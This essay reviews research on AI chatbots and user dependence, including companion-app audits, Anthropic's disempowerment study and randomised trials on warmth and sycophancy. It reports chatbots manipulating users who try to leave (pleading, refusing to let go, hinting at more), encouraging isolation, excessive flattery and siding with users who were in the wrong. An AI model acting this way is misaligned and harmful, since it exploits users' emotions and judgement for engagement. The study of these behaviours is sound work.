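Engagement can rise because a product gets better or because it takes more from its users. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a position paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, addresses the second case. It extends the idea of a dark pattern, an interface designed to trick people into spending money or giving up data. A relationship-based deceptive pattern exploits people's urge to form and look after relationships so that they act in the product's interests instead of their own, which makes it extractive in the sense that applies to systems.

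They describe seven patterns, drawn from interviews with people in romantic relationships with an AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with characters on Character.ai:

- starting arguments, which can use up the free messages and leave the user facing a paywall
- encouraging the user to withdraw from friends or family
- creating false intimacy, for instance by treating an ordinary remark as a brave confession
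- ending every answer with an offer to do more
- asking to be looked after, as if the chatbot had needs
- giving excessive praise and agreement
- making users doubt their own judgement

One interviewee felt guilty about regenerating a reply in which her AI companion begged her not to forget it, because it seemed like ignoring what the companion had said. On Chai's app, regenerating the reply would have counted against it. If users who feel this guilt stop regenerating such replies, the company loses feedback that might have corrected the behaviour.

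These examples show that such behaviour exists, but not how common it is, and some of the ways of making money that Hiniker and colleagues describe are possibilities, not documented practices. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured more systematically how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

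| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers included Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, because they expected it to behave differently. The other five apps averaged 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

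To test these replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
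|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| A refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| A plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 70 |

The effect of the hint is large in relative terms, but it amounts to three or four messages and a little over a minute of extra time. The participants had also said goodbye because the study told them to, so they had less reason to leave than someone who needed to be elsewhere. Another experiment found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the effect doesn't depend on a long attachment.

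Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave. A system that rewards further messages would count those repeated goodbyes as successes.

Many people also kept chatting out of politeness. Even when the chatbot pretended to grab their arm, 43% of those who wrote back were courteous, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening. The two kinds of extraction may therefore work against each other, because someone who treats a chatbot curtly would be harder to exploit in this way than someone considerate.

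The column on quitting suggests which tactics would survive if a company trained or selected its models for retention. Pleading and refusing to let go annoy people, so those tactics might lose users in the long run. The hint kept people longest, and they were no more inclined to quit. Pressure against obvious manipulation could leave subtle manipulation in place, as with the vetoes in the experiments on simulated users.

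### Training, prompts or deliberate design

*Are you the customer, or the product?*, an article by the AI safety organisation LawZero, describes a hypothetical user who has made money for three months and wants to quit their job to trade shares. One chatbot asks open-ended questions and proposes a daily check-in, while another tells them they have a gift and should go for it. The article attributes both habits to training on signals such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, continued conversations and return visits.

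The evidence LawZero cites supports only part of this claim. Meta's models became warmer when trained on heart reactions, and OpenAI thinks thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. But the models trained on heart reactions also asked fewer follow-up questions, the opposite of what would keep someone talking. For companion apps, LawZero cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues. They leave open whether the apps' manipulative replies to goodbyes come from training, developers' instructions or some side effect of fine-tuning.

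Each explanation is plausible. Training for engagement could produce such goodbyes, because they make people send more messages. Yet Chai, which had published its method for rewarding continued conversation, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the audit came two years after the experiment and Chai may have changed its methods by then.

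The characters' instructions could also be responsible. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. If a character was written to be jealous or needy, a model that followed its instructions well would give jealous or needy goodbyes. The model might also have picked up the behaviour from fiction. Chai's 2023 chatbot was fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull, and people in novels rarely part politely.

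The most serious accusation is that developers designed this behaviour deliberately, and it is also the hardest to test from outside. Developers have a motive, because the apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, and Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid this behaviour. Neither fact establishes what the developers intended. Hiniker and colleagues cite lawsuits and press investigations that describe chatbots endorsing users' decisions to take their own lives, but these allegations don't establish why the chatbots did so.

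Meta trained models that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' heart reactions, then compared their behaviour. A companion-app company could use the same method to test whether rewarding engagement leads to manipulative goodbyes. It could run the same characters on models trained with and without that reward and count the manipulative goodbyes from each. It could also repeat the count without the character descriptions.

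### What developers say about reliance

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it had no release test for sycophancy. At the time, OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but it had not made that research part of its release process.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone may want working code without wanting to learn programming. This is close to the distinction between frequent use and dependence. But a person might object to relying on a chatbot at first and endorse it two years later because using it has changed what they want.

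Both documents state aims, but it is harder to measure whether a model meets them for reliance than for sycophancy, which a tester can often spot in a single answer. Hiniker and colleagues propose regular tests based on what psychologists know about manipulation and insecure attachment between people, and say that companies should never optimise for engagement or attachment. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes shows that outsiders can already run a simple test of this kind without access to the model or the company's data.

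Such tests measure how a chatbot behaves, not whether its users have become dependent on it. A chatbot could politely let every user leave and encourage them to call their friends, and the message-writer might still come back the next day because they could not write to their partner without it. To detect that dependence, a company would have to follow its users over time and find out what they can do without the product.

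## What conversation records show about approval and reliance

Some users tell a chatbot that they can't manage without it. A company can search its records for such statements, and for less direct signs that people are relying on the chatbot's judgement instead of their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this with 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote the study. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also examines which conversations users rate highly and what a preference model rewards, so it is relevant to the first two links of the loop as well as to dependence.

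### What the study counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone who cares about a local forest asks a chatbot to write their comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express their position, they are disempowered because their action doesn't fit their values, even though they understood the facts and knew what they valued.

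A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the opportunity for this kind of harm. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses it in the patient's interest.

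The potential takes three forms:

- Reality distortion potential arises when a chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking it to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, such as what to write to a partner.

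The study also rates four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability.

None of the three forms is the same as dependence. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to live by their values. The researchers' example of a harmless loss is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A person can also be disempowered without being dependent, for example by sending a single AI-written message that misrepresents them. The reliance factor comes closest to dependence, because its moderate level requires the user to have difficulty functioning without AI.

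### How the researchers classified the conversations

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 62% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets staff study usage without reading individual chats, and worked in three steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as pure coding, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or 7.35%.
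2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three forms and the four factors.
3. Opus summarised the behaviour it had found, software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group.

To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. Most of the study's results count conversations rated moderate or severe, so even a one-level error changes the count if it falls between mild and moderate.

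The check also deliberately included many severe cases, so it is a poor guide to how often Opus raises false alarms about ordinary chats. Severe reality distortion is so rare that if Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to one conversation in 2,000, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases in the results. The screening step may reduce false alarms, though the researchers didn't measure this. Screening also misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed 11.7% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three forms.

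The study's biggest limitation for detecting dependence is that it examines each conversation on its own. If the message-writer opens a new chat for each difficult message to their partner, two hundred messages over a year will look like two hundred unremarkable requests. The same requests in one long chat would be much more likely to stand out.

### Rare overall, but common in personal conversations

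Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two forms was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues point out that even small shares amount to many conversations at scale. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

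The order changes when moderate cases count as well. The table below shows how many conversations the study examined more closely for each pattern, and roughly what share of the whole sample they represent.

| Pattern, moderate or severe | Conversations | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 31,222 | 2.1% |
| Action distortion potential | 13,172 | 0.9% |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 7,883 | 0.5% |
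| Reality distortion potential | 7,200 | 0.5% |
| Attachment | 4,150 | 0.3% |
| Reliance and dependency | 3,850 | 0.3% |

Handing over decisions and actions is therefore the most common of the three forms, though it is rarely extreme. It is also the form that most resembles compliance rather than sycophancy.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with about 5% on healthcare and wellness and under 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, which lowered the overall average, so that average understates the rate in conversations where emotional or practical dependence is most likely to develop.

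The potential for harm rose with each of the four factors, in most cases step by step. Conversations with stronger reliance were more likely to show this potential, and those that showed it were more likely to contain signs of actual harm. But a single transcript can't show whether relying on the chatbot made people hand over more decisions, or whether people in difficulty were more likely both to rely on it and to hand over decisions.

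### Scripts for other people's eyes

In conversations with action distortion potential, the chatbot most often supplied a complete script, and personal relationships were the most common subject. In one group of more extreme conversations, the chatbot wrote romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, chose the emojis and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users asked what to say, accepted the text with few or no changes, and came back with the reply to ask what to say next.

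Users accepted more often than they objected. Most of these conversations didn't escalate. People tended to return for help with one decision after another rather than hand over steadily larger ones. But most conversations involving reality distortion intensified as users built on each confirmation.

A few users came back to say what had happened. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. In one group of about 50 cases, people regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and wrote things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers note that these figures are probably too low, because a person can regret a message without returning to the same chat to say so.

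This kind of regret differs from dependence. The people who wrote "it wasn't me" could still recognise their own voice, and some said they should have trusted their intuition. Someone who could no longer write such messages might not object to how they sounded.

### Users who say they can't do without it

The conversations with moderate or severe reliance give more direct evidence. Some users asked for instructions before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Others worried about reaching their message limit, or returned compulsively after saying they would act on their own. In one group, users kept rephrasing the same question even though they got the same answer each time. The AI often told them they were seeking reassurance, and they often agreed and kept asking.

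These cases meet one part of the definition of dependence, because the users found their reliance hard to reduce. They also show that a chatbot can point out a habit without ending it. It is harder to judge whether the reliance harmed the users. Some said they couldn't think or make decisions alone, but a transcript doesn't show whether they could have done so a year earlier.

The evidence on relationships has the same problem. About a quarter of the heavily reliant users had no working support from other people, and most of the rest had some support, but with gaps. Reliance on the AI might have pushed friends and family away, or people without anyone else might have turned to the AI. Randomised trials are a better way to test which explanation is right.

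### Users who make the AI their servant

Sharma and colleagues designed a scale for people who treat the AI as a superior, but it also unintentionally captured users who dominate the AI. Among 539 conversations grouped under this scale, the most common role for the AI was expert or mentor, and the second most common was subordinate. In the latter conversations, users placed themselves above the AI, gave it titles such as "servant" or had it call them "Master", and scripted how it should obey.

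They treat these cases as a flaw in the classifier, but suggest that such exchanges might inflate a user's sense of authority or control. This is close to the worry about extractive users, but elaborate scripts for obedience are not terse or hurried, so they aren't written in an instrumental style. The people who wrote them also sought domination from the start, whereas the theory of norm leakage concerns ordinary users who fall into the habit of giving orders because it works.

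The number of such conversations can't show how common the behaviour is, because Opus found them by mistake while searching for something else. None of the study's seven scales would capture a user who types bare commands all day without asking for a title.

### Flagged conversations earned more approval

The result most relevant to the loop comes from a second dataset of Claude conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary ones. The researchers sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025 and classified them in the same way. Overall, 79.8% of ratings were positive. For all three forms, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

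Sharma and colleagues checked whether the topics people discussed could explain this, and found consistent patterns across topics. They conclude that users may favour these interactions in the short term, and that training on such ratings could create a bad incentive. This is evidence from real users for the first link, which was only an assumption in the experiments with simulated users.

However, the study's definitions weaken this result. Severe reality distortion requires that the user rarely or never pushes back, and moderate cases usually involve a user who doesn't question the AI. The screening instructions also treat correcting the AI as a sign of healthy use. Suppose a chatbot tells two people that their neighbour is spying on them. One is grateful, while the other objects and clicks thumbs-down. The first conversation is more likely to receive a high severity rating, so flagged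 conversations would tend to have satisfied users even if people in general disliked such answers.

Conversation length may add to this, because many of the flagged patterns unfold over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike a chatbot's manner will often leave before then. Users also rate a single answer, while the classification covers everything that came before it, so a user might approve of the last draft and have no view on the pattern as a whole. Users weren't shown a second answer either, so the ratings can't show whether they would have preferred one that left the decision to them.

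Timing is a smaller problem. The approval rate across all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and flagged conversations also became more common, so a disproportionate share of them come from months with high ratings. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would give them a positive rate of 80.7%, about 0.9 points above the overall figure, so it could explain a small gap in approval but not a large one.

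Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief because of the chatbot received more positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs of actual action distortion, which often include regret. (The study also reports low ratings for actual value judgement distortion, but the researchers had found no positive examples to check that classifier against.) People's approval thus seems to stay high until they recognise a harm and then fall, much as the shoppers' satisfaction fell only after they learned what they had bought.

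### Some people may simply want to defer

Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation for the high ratings, a "robust human desire to defer". Their framework doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself. Adults sometimes choose to give others authority over themselves, and a tired person who asks someone else to choose dinner loses nothing that matters to them.

If this explains the ratings, people already wanted to hand over decisions before they used a chatbot, and training on their approval would simply reinforce that preference. The first two links would hold without the third and fourth.

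The ratings fit this explanation as well as they fit the loop. The fourth link concerns a change in what the same people approve of, but the comparison pools 14 months of feedback from many people. Comparing one person's ratings from their first and twelfth months would be more informative than collecting many more pooled ratings.

### A preference model that leaned neither way

Users' clicks affect later models only if developers train on them. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

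The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering reply, such as a request to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. The researchers then had the preference model choose the best reply from larger and larger sets. If it favoured disempowering replies, it would choose them more often as the sets grew.

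The preference model did not substantially change how often such replies appeared. For comparison, the researchers also simulated one preference model that always avoided such replies and another that always chose them.

This counts against a strong version of the second link for this preference model, because there was little difference in reward for training to act on. But if a model already tends to make decisions for people, training with this preference model would do little to stop it.

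Individual cases show why the average might come out even. In one, a user with a report due at five hadn't eaten by early afternoon and asked the AI to decide what they should do. A reply that ordered them to stop and eat scored 0.838. Another, which scored −0.139, gave the same advice but added that the user knew their own situation best and asked what seemed doable. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would pick the first reply about 73% of the time.

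The first reply doesn't seem very harmful, and many people would find it kinder. The study counts it as disempowering because it takes the decision away from the user. The study also reports that its AI judge was noisy and sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". A preference model that ignored such phrases would look neutral in this test, whatever its effect on people's independence.

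The test was also limited by its artificial prompts and its use of a single preference model, which only chose among finished replies, as Chai's reward model did. Testing an older and a newer preference model on the same replies could show whether the reward had moved towards compliance between generations, as we would expect from the loop.

### A rise over one year

Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in the conversations, but not in the preference model. In the thumbs data, moderate and severe potential became more common between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, with a marked rise around June 2025. All four amplifying factors also became more common. Each of the combined categories was still below 10% of rated conversations at the end of the period. Moderate vulnerability rose the most and reached about 4%, while signs of actual reality distortion peaked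 at about 1% in August and then partly declined.

If the feedback loop were operating, one would expect a rise across several generations of models, but several other causes could also produce that rise.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People discuss more personal topics | All six high-risk topics took a larger share of the feedback | Rates also rose within those topics |
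| New models behave differently | The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025 | It took several months, instead of appearing at once |
| Different people give feedback | Signs of vulnerability rose sharply | The study doesn't follow individual users |
| People confide more as they get used to AI | The same rise in vulnerability | The same gap |
| Fewer people complain about basic errors | Software's share of the feedback fell as models improved | Nobody measured why people chose to rate |

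The last explanation could hold even if nobody behaves differently towards the AI. If better models give people fewer reasons to click thumbs-down on broken code, personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

Only the fourth cause resembles the third link, and the resemblance is ambiguous because someone who has learned to trust a chatbot with their worries has changed a habit but may not have become more dependent. The researchers think several causes probably operated together, and they raise the possibility of feedback loops in which new releases change who uses Claude, who rates it and how they behave. Their data can't separate these effects.

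They also compared each topic's monthly share of the feedback with its rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.83 for personal relationships and 0.92 for mental health. Both quantities rose during the year, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated, so these figures don't show that people are drawn to topics with more disempowerment potential. For software development the correlation was −0.92, since its share of the feedback was falling. The researchers describe how such correlations could arise even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic.

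Feedback data also differs from ordinary use. In the screening test, about 22% of rated conversations passed the screen as possibly relevant, compared with about 7% of ordinary conversations in December 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but personal and emotionally charged conversations seem to be about three times as common among rated chats. The rise is therefore a poor guide to what most users do, but it matters more for the feedback loop because a company that trains on ratings learns from the conversations people rate.

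All of this evidence comes from one company's product, and the company's own models classified it. Anthropic has acknowledged that the analyses AI labs publish often address questions the labs chose themselves, and has since piloted a programme in which three outside institutions designed and ran studies on Claude data. The researchers have published their classification prompts, so another developer could apply the same scales to its own records.

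### Users who notice, and some who leave

Users don't always approve of a compliant chatbot. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum discuss sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so many contributors already knew about the problem.

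Some of these users devised their own tests. One proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and found that it supported them regardless of merit. Others gave the same prompt to rival chatbots, or asked a question twice with different framing to see whether the answer changed to match. These methods work best when the user already knows enough to recognise a bad answer. They work less well for someone who asks whether they treated their partner fairly, because that person has no benchmark to judge the answer against.

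Once they had noticed, people responded in four main ways, each with different consequences for later models.

| Response | Example | What could reach training |
|---|---|---|
| Work around it | Tell ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, or ask neutral questions that hide the preferred answer | Approval of more critical answers, if the user rates them |
| Ignore it | Skip the compliments and read the rest | Approval of the whole answer, compliments included |
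| Switch | Move to a chatbot that pushes back | Nothing further from this user for the old product |
| Withdraw | Stop using AI for companionship or advice, and keep it for practical tasks | Ratings of practical tasks only |

About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions or prompts meant to reduce sycophancy. This shows that some people who had used ChatGPT enough to tire of its compliance resisted it, which fits the earlier finding that users can come to prefer more functional models. If these people rated critical answers highly, their feedback would work against the loop.

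Others wanted the warmth, and some said that validation had helped them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. One self-described mental health practitioner defended it as healing. Noshin and colleagues classed about 10% of the discussion as positive towards sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% as negative. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction.

These percentages are very rough because the researchers counted words from lists, and their search terms included "letter", "press" and "upset", which bring in posts about other things. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more technically minded than the public, and those who post about a chatbot's flattery have already noticed it. The study shows that some users resist and how they do so, but not how many.

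Whether users leaving weakens the loop depends on what the company measures. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, and half of the dissatisfied users then leave. Approval rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody has changed their mind. Claude's share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.7% over the year. This could in principle have happened the same way if about four in ten negative ratings had disappeared, but better models are at least as plausible an explanation.

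People who stop treating AI as a companion, like the user who described doing so on Reddit, may keep rating its code and recipes but no longer rate personal conversations. More of the ratings for those conversations would then come from people who value constant validation, so the ratings would favour compliance more strongly where dependence is most likely. A company that also tracked how often people returned to personal topics would see that some had stopped, but not why.

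## Randomised trials of whether AI use makes people dependent

Many heavily reliant Claude users had little support from other people, but their conversations couldn't show whether the reliance or the lack of support came first. A randomised trial can answer that kind of question because assigning people to different chatbots at random makes lonely people about equally common in each group. Loneliness is then unlikely to explain a clear difference that appears later.

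Trials vary in how closely they measure dependence. Some record people's habits, while others ask about intentions, such as whether someone would use a chatbot again, or attitudes, such as how attached they feel to it. Most of the results below concern intentions and attitudes, and an intention to return is only weak evidence of dependence.

### Adjusting how warm a chatbot is

Hannah Rose Kirk, Henry Davidson and colleagues ran a trial with 2,028 UK adults, which they report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Participants talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who began were still taking part on the last day.

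The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion and claims to have had experiences. It also reveals more about itself over time and acts as if it cares about how the user is doing.

Written instructions could produce this behaviour, but a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to act differently. The researchers therefore used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. From thousands of example replies, some relationship-seeking and some relationship-avoiding, the researchers trained a fixed list of numbers $v$ to add to the activations $h$ at one layer:

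$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

A positive multiplier $\lambda$ makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1. Each participant kept one value all month. In a separate test with slightly stronger steering, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the steered model, but shifted models given only written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale.

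Changing the dose affected the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On a test of sycophancy, the model scored 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 and 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used milder doses, but the warmer versions probably also agreed with people more, so it can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

The researchers also randomised what people talked about (their emotional and personal lives or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and, about a month later, answered more questions. The researchers recruited them from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between one session and a month of use are less reliable.

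### Less liking, more wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may enjoy a game less each month and still want to play it more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot could also increase wanting while liking declined.

They measured liking by asking people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot had been. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The table shows the average difference between the warmer versions (positive doses) and the cooler ones (negative doses), on scales from 0 to 100.

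| Outcome | Warmer minus cooler | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Attitude |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | Attitude |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Attitude |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Attitude |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Attitude |
| Reliance | +2.7 | Partly a self-reported habit |
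| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Intention |

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warmer versions had fallen and ratings of the cooler ones had risen. Sadness rose by about two points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions.

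Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect a reaction to the ending more than a steadily growing attachment. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on, especially by the warmer versions, so the rise doesn't look like an ordinary friendship maturing either.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 release matched a dose of about 0.28. If products kept getting warmer, they would reach the dose that creates the most attachment before the one that people find excessive.

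The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, about three times the effect of warmth. That gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Making a chatbot less warm might therefore do little to reduce reliance in someone who brings it every problem with their partner.

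Memory had almost no effect on attachment, which counts against the idea that a chatbot becomes harder to give up as it learns about its user. But a month may be too short to test this properly, and the chatbot in this trial didn't write messages on anyone's behalf. Warmth may also have made memory less important, because people who had a warmer version without memory were more likely to think it remembered them.

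The researchers then looked for individuals who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. 23% of participants fitted this pattern. About one additional person fitted it for every 23 who had a warmer version instead of a cooler one. The effect was larger, at one additional person for every 11, when people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer version were compared with people who discussed policy with a cooler one. The main classification counts only the direction of each change, so someone could fit the pattern by wanting the chatbot slightly more and liking it slightly less.

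The only direct measure of behaviour came at the end. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% said goodbye. Moderately warm versions received the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also received many, so warmer versions as a group did not receive clearly more than cooler ones. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, although that comparison was not randomised. Participants may have said goodbye mainly out of politeness, which also kept some people chatting to companion apps after they had tried to leave.

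### No clear change in wellbeing

Attachment becomes dependence only if it harms the person in some way. Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These margins are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect over the month. Warmer versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank as the month went on.

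People who discussed emotional topics for the month ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have caused people to miss a benefit without directly harming them. This explanation is tentative because the single-session group was not randomised.

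The researchers fixed the dose and the schedule, so lonelier people couldn't choose a warmer chatbot or talk to it every evening. This makes it unlikely that the effects on attachment arose because lonely people seek out chatbots. But the trial ended when participants lost access to the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether they still missed it a week later. It also provides little evidence about people in crisis, and a small average effect wouldn't be reassuring about the risk to them.

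### One conversation with a chatbot that takes the user's side

Dependence can also harm a person's judgement and relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that sides with users makes them less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots affirm users' actions. They gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers thousands of requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. In their 2025 preprint, they had reported 50%.

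On general advice questions, people endorsed what the asker had done 39% of the time. The models' rate was on average 48 higher, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87%. The rate counts only answers that clearly took a side, which excluded many of the models' answers.

The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero and the models could disagree only by siding with the writer. Even so, a person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel is much more likely to be told they were right than someone who asks that forum.

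Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, 804 and 801 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either sided with them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

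| Outcome | Imagined quarrel (first experiment) | Real quarrel (live chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Intention to use it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

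Each percentage compares people whose chatbot sided with them to people whose chatbot didn't. The live chat better reflects ordinary use, and its effects on judgement are much smaller. People's willingness to apologise, try to make things better and change something about themselves fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

These are intentions and attitudes, measured immediately afterwards. The closest measure of behaviour was a message participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In it, 75% of those whose chatbot had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had sided with them. The researchers don't appear to have sent these messages to anyone, and nobody checked whether the real quarrels were resolved.

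The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because every participant got either approval or criticism. The approving chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise, or the critical one may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral answers as approval. People may read real chatbots' neutral answers the same way, in which case a developer couldn't avoid influencing users just by having the chatbot decline to take a side.

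Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that the answer came from a person changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a chatbot sound colder or labelling it clearly as an AI would probably do little to protect people's judgement if it still told them they had done nothing wrong.

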